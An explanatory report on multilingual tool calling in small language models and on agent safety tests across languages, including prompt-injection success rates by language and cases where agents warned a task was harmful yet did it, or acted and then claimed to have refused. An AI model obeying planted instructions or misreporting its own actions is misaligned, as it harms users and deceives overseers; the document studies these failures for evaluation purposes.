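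A judge model can also create a gap between languages by itself, which matters for safety tests too. The team translated 153 recorded runs and had their judge score them in each language. Human graders had passed 65.4% of the originals. The judge passed 66.7% in English and 62.1% in Hindi, a gap of 4.6 points, even though the agent's actions were identical. Translation errors may have caused some of this gap.

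### When a model scores too low to fall

As the comparison of Llama models showed, a model can't lose more points in another language than it scores in English. The smallest of them, Llama 3.2 1B, scored too low on MASSIVE-Agents to show which language it handles best. Its highest score was 1.59% (German) with the first prompt and 2.10% (English) with the second, or three and four correct calls out of about 190.

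The same limit affects comparisons between larger models. Caciolai and colleagues tested four Qwen3.5 models and found that the gap between English and the other languages was wider for models with higher scores. The table shows the English scores and the averages for the other ten languages, both calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Model (total parameters) | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Share of English score kept |
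|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 18% | 10% | 8.1 | 55% |
| 122 billion | 20% | 12% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 27 billion | 28% | 17% | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397 billion | 32% | 19% | 12.7 | 60% |

The strongest model loses the most points but keeps about the same share of its English score as the two below it. The results support the team's conclusion that larger models don't close the gap, but whether the gap widens depends on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the English score.

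Mukherjee and colleagues used cause-and-effect questions with two options, so guessing gets about half of them right. Qwen3-235B scored 33% on these questions in its worst language. Random guessing should have done better, so part of the loss probably comes from missing or misread answers.

If a small model scores near zero even in English, a tester needs easier tasks or separate scores for each stage. A shorter list of functions may raise the English score enough to make a drop in other languages detectable. If the score stays near zero, the test can show that the model is unusable but not how much the language matters.

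### What a credible comparison reports

A reader needs the scores for English and each other language on the same tasks, with the same prompt and software. Each score should come with the share of outputs that the parser couldn't read. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest not ranking a model if that share is above about 20%. That threshold is a judgement call, and a lower share still matters if the failures are concentrated in one language.

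The size of the gap depends on how one combines repeated runs. On the phone tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 14.0 points for a single attempt, 9.1 when one success in three runs was enough (pass@3), and 17.5 when all three runs had to succeed (pass^3). Caciolai and colleagues use pass@3 for their main results, but pass^3 matters more for an unsupervised agent.

Scores are often less certain than they appear in the tables. With about 190 requests per language, as in the smaller MASSIVE-Agents set, a score of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.5 to 15%. For Khmer, which has 53 requests, the interval for the same score is about 4 to 21%.

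When both languages have the same tasks, a paired test uses the data better. Let b be the number of tasks that the model solves only in English and c the number that it solves only in the other language. McNemar's test, which the Meta team used, ignores the tasks with the same outcome in both. An approximate version calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats values above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. Suppose a model solves 12 more of 160 tasks in English than in Amharic. If b is 14 and c is 2, then z is 3, which is strong evidence of a gap. If b is 30 and c is 18, the difference in score is the same but z is only 1.7. The second model's results vary a lot from task to task, so the 12-task difference could easily be luck.

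A translation audit can focus on the tasks that no run solves. If any run solves a task in Amharic, the translated task is evidently solvable, though it may still be easier or harder than the original. In the phone test, Claude solved 74.5% of the combinations of task and language at least once, which left about a quarter to investigate. The team estimates that translation made 6.4% of all combinations impossible. A small model will solve fewer tasks, so it helps to run a stronger model first and have a speaker of the language check the tasks that model never solves.

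## Training small models to use tools in other languages

A fair test can show that a small model calls tools less reliably in Hindi than in English, but it can't show the cause. If the model is too small to learn Hindi well, the user needs a larger one, which may not fit on a phone. If its training data contained too few Hindi tool calls, a developer can create more examples and keep the small model. Developers have now trained small models for tool calling in Arabic, Bulgarian, Hindi and Tamil, and their results help distinguish the two explanations.

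### The same model trained in English or Arabic

In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) changed only the language of a model's training examples. They took two English collections of tool calls, Glaive and xLAM, and used Google's Gemini to translate the requests and argument values into Arabic. They trained one copy of Fanar, a 9-billion-parameter Arabic model, on the English version and another on the Arabic version. The table shows both copies' results on Arabic requests, for which the correct argument values were generally in Arabic.

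| Arabic test requests | Right function, English training | Right function, Arabic training | Whole call right, English training | Whole call right, Arabic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Glaive | 99% | 99% | 69% | 78% |
| From xLAM | 97% | 98% | 61% | 75% |
| Eight new functions | 66% | 82% | 45% | 77% |
| A new function for questions about Islam | 25% | 47% | 14% | 36% |

On requests from the two collections, English training was enough to teach the model which function to choose in Arabic, but not which argument values to give. Ersoy and colleagues read a sample of the errors and found that 53% of those on Arabic requests were values in the wrong language, typically English when the correct value was in Arabic. Training in the user's language reduced this error, as it did in Amazon's Spanish experiments, and lowered the share of correct calls in English by at most 3 percentage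 points.

The team also trained a version of Fanar that could already follow instructions, using either English examples alone or examples in both English and Arabic. Adding Arabic examples narrowed the gap between Arabic and English requests from 20 to 14 points on Glaive and from 24 to 11 on xLAM. The lack of Arabic examples therefore explains roughly a third to a half of the gap for this model. The rest could come from translation errors, the model's weaker Arabic or its size, which the experiment didn't vary.

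### Bulgarian tool calls at three sizes

Emanuilov (2025), in *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, gave the same training to three sizes of BgGPT, a family of models that already handled Bulgarian well but had trouble with tools. Emanuilov wrote sample conversations by hand and used them to prompt GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which generated most of the 10,035 training conversations. The users and the assistant write in Bulgarian, while 87% of the function descriptions are in English, as they would be in most real software.

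The conversations also cover when not to call a tool. In 68% of them the assistant asks for more information, and in 17% it declines to use an unsuitable function. Emanuilov trained the models, called TUCAN, with LoRA. This method freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, in this case about 1% of the total.

The test has 120 cases. Half need a tool call, and in the other half the right response is to answer directly, ask a question or say that no tool fits.

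| Parameters | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Gain in test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 50.0% | 78.8% | 28.8 | about 35 |
| 9 billion | 78.3% | 86.7% | 8.3 | 10 |
| 27 billion | 86.7% | 87.5% | 0.8 | 1 |

The gains are smaller for the larger models because the three models had different faults before training. The smallest failed all 60 cases that needed a tool call and passed all 60 that didn't, the same score it would get by never calling a tool. The scoring software only recognised calls in one marked format, so it may have missed some that the model wrote differently. After training, the model got 40 of the 60 calls right and failed about five of the cases that needed no call.

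The 9-billion-parameter model had the opposite problem. When a request left out necessary information, it usually made a call anyway, handling only 30% of these cases correctly. Training raised that to 100%, a gain of 14 cases. The total gain was only 10 cases, so the model must have done slightly worse on the rest. The largest model had neither problem to the same degree, and its gain of one case could easily be luck.

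The trained 2.6-billion-parameter model matched the untrained 9-billion-parameter one, so training helped about as much as using the larger model. The trained 9-billion-parameter model still scored 8 points higher than the trained smaller one, so size still mattered among these small models. Emanuilov didn't run the test in English, so we can't tell from the results how much of a language gap training closed.

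To check whether the models had lost other abilities, Emanuilov gave them four Bulgarian multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Scores changed by between −2.1 and +1.5 points, not much more than the measurement error. These tests don't cover English, long conversations or the refusal of harmful requests. Refusals are worth testing separately because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, according to earlier research cited in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models.

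### A 270-million-parameter model for Arabic

*From Language to Action in Arabic* (Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that training data matters more than model size. The researchers trained FunctionGemma, a Google model with only 270 million parameters, on about 41,000 Arabic requests. Before this training, the model's output was unreadable 87% of the time when a request needed a tool call, and afterwards less than 1% of the time.

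Much of the work went into repairing the training data. Each example ran to about 4,900 tokens because the prompt described every function, but the training software cut the text off at 2,048 tokens. This removed the answer, so the model was never trained on the call it was supposed to learn. Describing only five functions per example shortened the typical prompt to about 800 tokens. A filter had also treated empty optional arguments as errors and thrown out thousands of good examples, including every example for six of the functions.

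Nacar and colleagues conclude that reliable Arabic tool calling does not depend mainly on model size. Their results support this for the format of the call, but only 20% of the trained model's outputs were fully correct. Most of the rest named a nonexistent or unsuitable function, or had wrong arguments. It is also unclear how much of the model's failure before this training was due to Arabic, because Google intended FunctionGemma as a starting point for further training, and Nacar and colleagues report no English score for comparison.

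### What training and validation contributed in a shared task

Tuwaiq Academy's *AISA-ArabicFC* (2026) was a competition on similar data, with about 12,000 requests in standard Arabic and four groups of dialects. Systems had to choose a function from a short list and fill in its arguments, or make no call. The ranking weighted the choice of function at 40% and the arguments, which had to match the reference exactly, at 60%.

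The table combines the organisers' own tests with the competition results, including the entry that Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026) describe in *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC*.

| System | Right function | All arguments right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 92.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, three examples in the prompt | 85.4% | 12.2% |
| Trained model with 270 million parameters | 98.2% | 54.1% |
| QMUL_AK (ALLaM, 7 billion parameters) | 99.4% | 88.0% |
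| Best result by any team | 99.7% | 88.2% |

The 270-million-parameter model probably beat GPT-4o because it had learned the dataset's conventions. GPT-4o interpreted the requests well enough to pick the right function 93% of the time. In one example, a user asks in Arabic about the weather in Doha in three days, and the correct call copies the city's name in Arabic but turns the word for "three" into 3.0. A model can learn this format by training on thousands of such calls, while GPT-4o would have to infer it without that training.

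Among the trained models, the one with 270 million parameters got 54% of the arguments right, while the best teams' models, with several billion parameters, reached about 88%. Their training methods also differed, so the gap can't all be attributed to size. Size seemed to matter little beyond a few billion parameters, since the winning team used Qwen3-4B and narrowly beat the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM.

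Khairallah and Zubiaga trained ALLaM with LoRA and then passed its output through a validator, which removed arguments that weren't in the schema and replaced calls to unavailable functions with no call. On 545 development requests, the validator changed one output, raising function accuracy from 99.6% to 99.8% and leaving argument accuracy at 89.2%. The trained model made no formatting errors, so constrained decoding would have had just as little to correct.

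Nearly all of the system's accuracy therefore came from the model, but the paper gives no score for ALLaM before training, so it's unclear how much the training added. The clearest experiment tested the effect of giving the tokens of the call more weight in training than the tokens of the reasoning before it. With equal weights, argument accuracy fell by 2 points, or 10 requests out of 500. Repeating the rarer dialects and the examples without a call seemed to help by a point or less. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

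One track of the competition awarded 20% of the score for including written reasoning. Khairallah and Zubiaga openly replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed Arabic sentence for each function and received full marks for that part. An auditor could not tell from such a log how the model chose which function to call.

QMUL_AK also ranked first for consistency across dialects, with the smallest gap between its best and worst dialect scores. Every ranked system did worst on Maghrebi, the dialects of north-west Africa, which make up 1.3% of the data. That fits the view that a lack of data causes the low scores, but the test set had only 11 Maghrebi requests. Those 11 requests determined a fifth of each system's score because the ranking weighted the five varieties equally.

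### A Hindi-trained model beside much larger ones

Kamath, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs*, translated 2,251 questions from the second version of BFCL into Hindi but left the functions and reference answers in English. The table shows some of the scores, with reasoning off or set to low in models that allowed a choice.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi | 4 billion | 52.8% |
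| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 50.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 8 billion | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 31.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 41.5% |
| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | 48.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 49.5% |

Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi, which NVIDIA trained for Hindi, scored highest among the small models and beat one with a hundred times as many parameters. Kamath and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, take this as a sign that training for a specific language helps. They may be right, but the family's ordinary 4-billion-parameter model has no score on this test, so we can't tell whether the lead came from the Hindi training or from something else in how NVIDIA trained the model. Several larger models outscored it, and turning on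 reasoning raised Sarvam-M from 48.6% to 59.5%.

Nobody checked the translations in this test. When the same team had people check machine-translated arithmetic problems for another Hindi test, the checkers flagged about 10% as inaccurate, so a similar share of these questions may be faulty. The reference answers are in English, and models lose marks for writing values in another language. Part of Nemotron's lead could therefore come from a habit of writing values in English.

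Broad multilingual training doesn't by itself produce good tool calls. Aya-Expanse-8B had extra training in many languages, yet it scored 16 points lower than Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi, and in the Microsoft study almost a third of its runs produced no readable trace.

### A Tamil model trained from scratch

The models described so far were all built on existing models, usually trained on far more English than anything else. Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil. They then fine-tuned it on 222,662 examples of conversation, translation and tool use. Computing and paid services for this model and an earlier, smaller one cost about $13,900.

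Training a model from scratch let its developers build a token vocabulary for Tamil. The model averages 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, compared with 9.44 for Qwen2.5, so an 8,192-token context window holds about 5,300 Tamil words instead of about 870. That extra room may matter as much as better knowledge of Tamil for an agent that has to reread its instructions and the whole conversation at every step.

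The evidence on tool calling is thin. Agaram chose the expected function on all 25 test prompts and filled in the arguments exactly on 16. With so few prompts, the true rate of fully correct calls could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Both scores are probably too high, because the training data includes the functions' schemas and the team used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to release. The team reports no tool scores for other models on these prompts.

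Kumaresan and colleagues report that the model often gets facts wrong and doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, and they advise against relying on it for medical, legal, financial or crisis advice. A lookup tool could make up for some of the missing knowledge, but no tool would make the model refuse harmful requests reliably.

The team's earlier model, with 1.5 billion parameters, began copying passages from its input after training on general instruction data. When the team trained a Qwen model of about the same size on the same data, it started copying too, so the data was the likely cause.

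Preparing good training data also required people who could read Tamil. When the team read 41 passages rejected by an automatic filter that had seemed safe, they found that 37 were usable Tamil. Almost half the messages in a public trial were in Tamil typed with Latin letters and mixed with English, a style with no standard spelling. Training a model only on formal Tamil text would give it few examples of the way many of its users write.

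### What size still adds

*Jais 3* comes closest to varying model size while keeping the training method the same. It took six existing models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and trained them further on Arabic, including agent tasks. This raised their average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. The table shows scores for five of the models on two of those tests. One consists of exam questions, and the other checks whether a model follows instructions about Arabic spelling and word forms.

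| Parameters | Exam questions | Arabic-specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 70.4% | 91.1% |
| 3.7 billion | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| 7 billion | 85.2% | 91.6% |
| 32 billion | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| 375 billion | 89.3% | 93.9% |

Model size made almost no difference to how well the models followed instructions. The smallest model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 84.2%, although the Jais team wrote the test and had trained its models on similar instructions. Scores on the exam questions rose with each increase in size, with the largest gain between 0.9 and 3.7 billion parameters.

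Neither test involves tools, but the pattern resembles the Arabic tool-calling results. Writing a call in the right format is a narrow skill that even a 270-million-parameter model can learn from examples. Choosing among a few familiar functions is nearly as easy to teach. The trained models still made most of their errors when filling in the values, which requires broader knowledge of the language, such as how people in different regions say dates and amounts. A lack of training data seems to be the larger part of the problem for models with several billion parameters, while models with fewer than one billion are probably limited by their size as well.

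The Jais team ran short of natural Arabic text even though Arabic has more than 400 million speakers. Natural text supplied only about 19% of the further training on Arabic, and translated and synthetic text supplied about twice as much. Natural text would run out much sooner for Igbo or Amharic, and the models that produce the translations are weaker in those languages. None of these projects has tried to train a model to call tools in either language.

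### Functions the model has not seen

High scores after training may not carry over to new tools. In the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the English-trained copy of Fanar got 85 to 90% of English calls right on requests from the training collections, but 56% on the new functions and 33% on the one for questions about Islam. Language didn't cause this drop, since the training examples and the requests were both in English.

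When the team added examples of the new functions to the training data, accuracy rose to 99% or more in both languages. Qwen2.5-7B, a general multilingual model, improved from 64% to 95% on the Arabic requests for the eight functions. Part of this gain came from learning the exact wording needed to pass the test. Half of the sampled errors were harmless paraphrases, such as "Could you tell me what Islam is?" instead of "What is Islam?"

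The Arabic competition used the same 27 functions for training and testing, and Agaram had trained on the schemas in its test. TUCAN's training data covers about 2,200 topics, but the same author designed the test and used the same format. These scores are a reasonable guide for developers who can train a model on their app's fixed set of functions. They probably overstate how well an agent would handle whatever tools its user connects.

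A more demanding test would keep some functions out of the training data and use requests written by speakers of the language. Sadouk and Gadi wrote the requests, function descriptions and argument values in standard Arabic for *ArabFuncBench*. Such a test should also include plenty of requests that need no function call. Ersoy and colleagues found that general instruction training raised Fanar's accuracy in recognising when to use the new functions in Arabic from 66% to 86%. But its accuracy on requests that needed none of them fell from 97% to 74%, meaning it became much more likely to call a function when it shouldn't.

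## Agent safety tests run in several languages

Extra training can make a small model more likely to call a function when it shouldn't, as happened with Fanar in Arabic. An unwanted call is also a safety failure if, for example, it sends someone's bank details to a stranger. Safety tests for agents mostly check whether the agent refuses harmful requests from its user and whether it resists prompt injection, meaning harmful instructions planted in a web page, email or file the agent reads.

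### English as the default

Most widely used agent safety tests exist only in English. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) lists AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent as not multilingual. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) lists AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench as covering one language each.

| Test | Tasks | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 110 | Harmful requests from the user |
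| AgentDojo | 97 | Prompt injection |
| InjecAgent | about 1,000 | Prompt injection |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 | Unsafe behaviour of several kinds |

Other researchers have begun to adapt these tests. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), for example, uses AgentHarm's scenarios in longer, multilingual conversations.

Developers describe their own tests in documents called system cards. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes Anthropic's first measurement of the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages, but this tests ability rather than safety. Another Anthropic card from 2026 lists a multilingual test of factual honesty, but organises agent safety tests by type of misuse and attack. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes tests of malicious coding, malicious computer use, influence operations and prompt injection. Anthropic may have run some of these tests in other languages,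 but a reader can't learn from these descriptions how safe an agent would be in Hindi.

### Fraud and data leakage in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes the broadest test by public bodies. AI safety institutes and other public offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages.

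Most of the tasks came from public English-language tests, including all four in the table above, and the Kenyan team contributed ten new ones. Participants translated the tasks and tools, and native speakers checked the translations. The tools only simulated their effects.

There were 156 tasks per language. The dataset list adds up to 158, but the Kenyan team counted two fewer fraud tasks, and the published percentages fit 156. The tasks fall into three groups, each with its own definition of a pass:

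- In 93 tasks the user asks for something harmful, and the agent passes only by refusing.
- In 38 tasks the user's request is harmless but a tool returns a prompt injection. The agent passes if it does not act on the injection and does not refuse the user's request.
- In 25 tasks the request is harmless but unclear or risky, such as sending a file to one of two people with the same name. The agent passes by completing it safely or asking for clarification.

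One agent used a larger closed model and the other a smaller open one. The report doesn't name the models or give their sizes, so the smaller one may have more than 10 billion parameters. Each agent did each task once in each language, and people who knew the language labelled the runs.

| Language | Larger model, all tasks | Smaller model, all tasks | Larger model, harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
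| English | 57.1% | 24.4% | 49% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% | 44% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 43% |
| Swahili | 50.6% | 19.9% | 33% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 41% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 20.5% | – |
| Korean | 39.5% | 20.4% | – |
| Chinese | 39% | 27% | 31% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% | 22% |

Some of these figures are calculated from the language appendices. The Japanese and Chinese totals combine results for the three groups of tasks, and the Telugu totals are based on reported drops of about 25 and 10 points. The Korean team seems to have left out runs that its annotators couldn't judge, since its percentages match 55 passes in 140 runs and 22 in 107. Out of all 156 tasks, those passes would give rates of 35% and 14%. Leaving out such runs may also explain why the French and Korean teams put the larger model's English score at about 60%.

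The model mattered more than the language in most cases. The larger model scored higher in every language, by 12 points in Chinese and 33 in English. It did best in English, while the smaller model did better in French, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese than in English. Both did much worse than the models in the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation without tools. The highest pass rate for any category in this exercise was lower than the lowest in the previous one.

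The overall pass rate can hide a drop in refusals. In Swahili, the larger model's overall pass rate was 6 points lower than in English, a gap that could easily be chance. But it refused only 31 of the 93 harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 46 in English. Some of that difference was offset by the prompt injection tasks, where it passed 79% in Swahili and 66% in English. The overall rate is therefore of little use for judging whether scammers could misuse an agent in Swahili. The French team reached a similar conclusion and recommends reporting each group of tasks separately.

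The Korean team also compared larger and smaller versions of two open models. The larger version usually had the higher pass rate, but in one family it did worse on fraud. Judge models scored these runs, so the comparison is less reliable than the main results.

### The Farsi gap in numbers

The larger model had 74 passes in Farsi, down from 89 in English, and the smaller one had 32, down from 38. The smaller model's gap was narrower in percentage points (3.8 versus 9.6), which is how the Canadian team that analysed the Farsi runs describes it, but both models kept about the same share of their English score, 84% for the smaller and 83% for the larger.

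If the English and Farsi tasks were separate random samples, an approximate 95% interval for the gap would be

d ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, d is the difference between them and n is 156. For the larger model, this gives 9.6 ± 11.0 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 21. For the smaller one, it gives 3.8 ± 9.2, or about −5 to 13. Neither result rules out a gap of zero.

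The tasks were the same in both languages, however, so McNemar's test is more suitable. The report doesn't give the number of tasks each agent passed in only one language, but for the larger model the English-only passes must outnumber the Farsi-only ones by 15. The test's z for that model is therefore at least 2 if its outcomes differed between the languages on no more than 56 tasks.

The Korean team did publish its counts. Of 239 pairs of runs, 50 passed only in English and 9 only in Korean. This gives z = 41/√59, or 5.3, which is very strong evidence of a gap, though the counts pool both agents. The outcomes differed between languages in about a quarter of the pairs. If the same share differed in Farsi, or about 39 of the 156 tasks, z is about 2.4 for the larger model and 1.0 for the smaller one. So the larger model's drop in Farsi is probably real, but the smaller model's could easily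 be chance.

These calculations don't account for possible differences between repeated runs, or between the people who labelled the English runs and those who labelled the Farsi runs. Labelling alone can move a score by several tasks. For the smaller model's English runs on unclear or risky requests, the Japanese appendix gives a pass rate of 28% (7 of 25 tasks) and the Australian one gives 12% (3 of 25).

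The drop in Farsi also varied by type of risk. The pass rate on fraud fell by 17 points for the larger model and 15 for the smaller one. For leaks of sensitive information, it fell by 2 points for the larger model but rose by 8 for the smaller one. The Canadian team attributes the rise to the smaller model being worse at following instructions planted in Farsi, not to greater caution.

### Failed calls and contradictory behaviour

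Many runs failed for technical reasons. Even in English, the agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. In Telugu, technical failures affected 14% of the larger model's leakage tasks and 18% of the smaller one's, compared with 1.3% and 11.6% in English. These failures make safety scores harder to interpret, because an agent that tries and fails to complete a harmful action can look as if it refused.

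In several of the failures, the tool needed input in the user's language, but the agent used another language or script. The Canadian team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools. The agents sometimes converted the names back to Latin letters, so the lookup found nothing. In one Hindi task, one agent translated the names into English and failed, while the other kept them in Hindi and succeeded. In a Chinese task that required Chinese names, the agents planned and replied in Chinese but passed English values to the tools.

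The Farsi, Hindi and Telugu teams left function names in English, as is normal in programming, and translated text that the tools would search for or return. Names were sometimes translated in a task but not in the matching tool. The participants corrected many of these errors but couldn't test every translated function, so errors in the test caused some of the failures.

The Korean team also found that agents contradicted themselves. In some runs, the agent warned that a task was harmful and then did it. In others, it started the harmful action and then told the user that it had refused. A test based only on the final message would count the second kind of run as safe.

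Bonás and colleagues looked for this contradiction in a much larger set of runs. Their judge model found a harmful call alongside a refusal or objection in 8.6% of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. The share ranged from 3.2% in Spanish to 16.1% in Chinese. These rates are uncertain because a person who checked a sample in Portuguese agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's labels in this category.

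The Canadian team tried a different safeguard, a filter that checks each request before it reaches the agent. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier with 2 billion parameters that might fit on a phone, flagged 99% of the fraud prompts in Telugu and all of those in Farsi, along with 96.5% of the leakage prompts in each language. But 50 of the 79 leakage tasks start with a harmless request, and the team doesn't report how many of those the filter flagged. If the team ran the filter on all 79, it must have flagged most of the harmless requests too.

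### Disagreement between people and judge models

Human labelling is slow, so many safety tests rely on a judge model instead. Seah and colleagues had two judge models score every run and compared their scores with the human labels. One was a large closed model, and the other was a smaller open model whose developer says it supports only English. The table gives the share of runs on which each judge disagreed with the human labellers about whether the agent had passed.

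| Language | Fraud, larger judge | Fraud, smaller judge | Leakage, larger judge | Leakage, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Swahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Chinese | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

Overall disagreement for the two judges was 22% and 27% in Farsi, and between 35 and 40% for both in Telugu. The teams evidently didn't all count the same way. The main findings exclude runs that people couldn't judge and give lower ranges, 15 to 36% for the larger judge and 23 to 41% for the smaller one. In those findings, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Part of the high Chinese figures comes from runs that people couldn't judge, often because a call had failed or the agent had reached its limit of 25 steps.

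The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than people.

A judge's errors can also cancel out, making the judge look accurate. In the Japanese team's analysis of one agent's English runs, people and the judge each passed 88 of the 156 tasks. But the judge passed 61 of the harmful requests, compared with 46 for people, and only 10 of the prompt injection tasks, compared with 25, so they disagreed on at least 30 tasks.

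The judges were also inconsistent between languages. The Canadian team counted the cases in which people gave an agent the same label in English and Farsi but the judge gave it different ones. These made up 5% of cases for the larger judge and 15% for the smaller one. In one fraud task, both agents took the harmful action in English and in Telugu. The smaller judge marked this as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu.

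Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found a smaller difference between languages with a stronger judge, GPT-4o. A native speaker of each language rated 400 responses for harm on a five-point scale, and GPT-4o gave the same rating 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. With only one rater per language, some of that difference may come from the raters. Even so, a 5-point gap between English and Hindi means little if the only evidence is a judge model's scores.

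### MAPS: ability and security in twelve languages

In MAPS, Hofman and colleagues tested both how well agents work and how often attacks on them succeed. They translated 805 tasks from four English benchmarks into 11 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. Only the user's side changes, while the tools, documents and code stay in English, as they do for many agents today. All the agents in the table use GPT-5-mini.

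| Part of MAPS | Tasks | Measure | English | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 165 | Accuracy | 55.3% | 46.2% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 140 | Accuracy | 82% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 100 | Accuracy | 32% | 31.7% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Successful attacks | 32.7% | 47.3% |

A higher figure is worse only in the last row. Attacks succeeded more often in every other language than in English, with the largest difference, 26 points, in Chinese. The paper is inconsistent about whether the adversarial text was translated or left in English, so it is unclear whether the agents had more trouble recognising an attack in Chinese or resisting an English one in a Chinese conversation.

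Hofman and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the input is in natural language. GAIA and Agent Security Bench consist mostly of ordinary sentences, so translation changes nearly everything. MATH and SWE-bench contain many equations and a lot of code, which stay the same. Across the four benchmarks, the loss from switching language was larger where more of the input had been translated.

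The correlation rests on only four benchmarks, which also differ in many other ways. The best support for the explanation comes from one agent that was run on two of them. Using OpenAI's o1 model, the agent lost 12 points on GAIA outside English but hardly any on MATH. The paper reports a MATH loss of 0.1 points, although its results by language give about 1.3. A more direct test would vary the share of translated text within the same tasks. The explanation is still plausible. If it is correct, personal assistants are likely to do worse outside English, because people write their requests in words rather than equations.

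Translation errors could account for part of the loss. Native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations and judged 94% of those answerable. They did not check the answer keys, and Kim and colleagues found that mismatched answers caused much of the loss on a machine-translated version of GAIA.

Hofman and colleagues also translated the requests back into English before the agent saw them. This lowered the average rate of successful attacks from 47.3% to 40.4%, removing about half the gap to English. The rate in Portuguese fell from 57.0% to 30.5%, below the English rate, but in Hebrew it rose from 40.5% to 48.0%. Letting the agent decide whether to translate lowered the average only to 43.3%.

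One experiment used a small model, Qwen2 7B, on the security tasks. The table shows its rate of successful attacks beside that of GPT-5-mini.

| Language | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | 48.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Japanese | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| Portuguese | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 44.7% |
| Average of the 11 | 47.3% | 57.2% |

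The small model, Qwen2, was easier to attack in English and on average. It was most resistant in Chinese, the language in which GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable. Hofman and colleagues attribute this resistance to Qwen's strong training in Chinese and Japanese. Languages therefore have to be ranked separately for each model. The size of Qwen2's gap is less certain because another table in the paper gives its English rate as 53.4%.

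A model's ability in a language was also a poor predictor of its security in that language. GPT-5-mini lost the least accuracy on GAIA in Japanese, but attacks on it in Japanese succeeded 56% of the time.

Bonás and colleagues covered fewer languages but many more models. They tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by sex, in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. When the system prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests, 14 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often, and 12 had the same rate in both languages, mostly zero. The difference was small for most models, but Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully on 1.2% of the English requests and 40.2% of the Hindi ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests, and no bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translations. But a bad translation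 would have affected all 30 models, so it can't easily explain such a large increase in one of them.

### Languages that lack data and evaluators

MAPS and Lumen-bench leave out the languages with the least training text, and the joint exercise includes only one language native to sub-Saharan Africa, Swahili. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines which African languages are ready for a safety benchmark, based on how much text exists in each language, how well models translate into it, how many people speak it and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy.

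| Group | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Ewe |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

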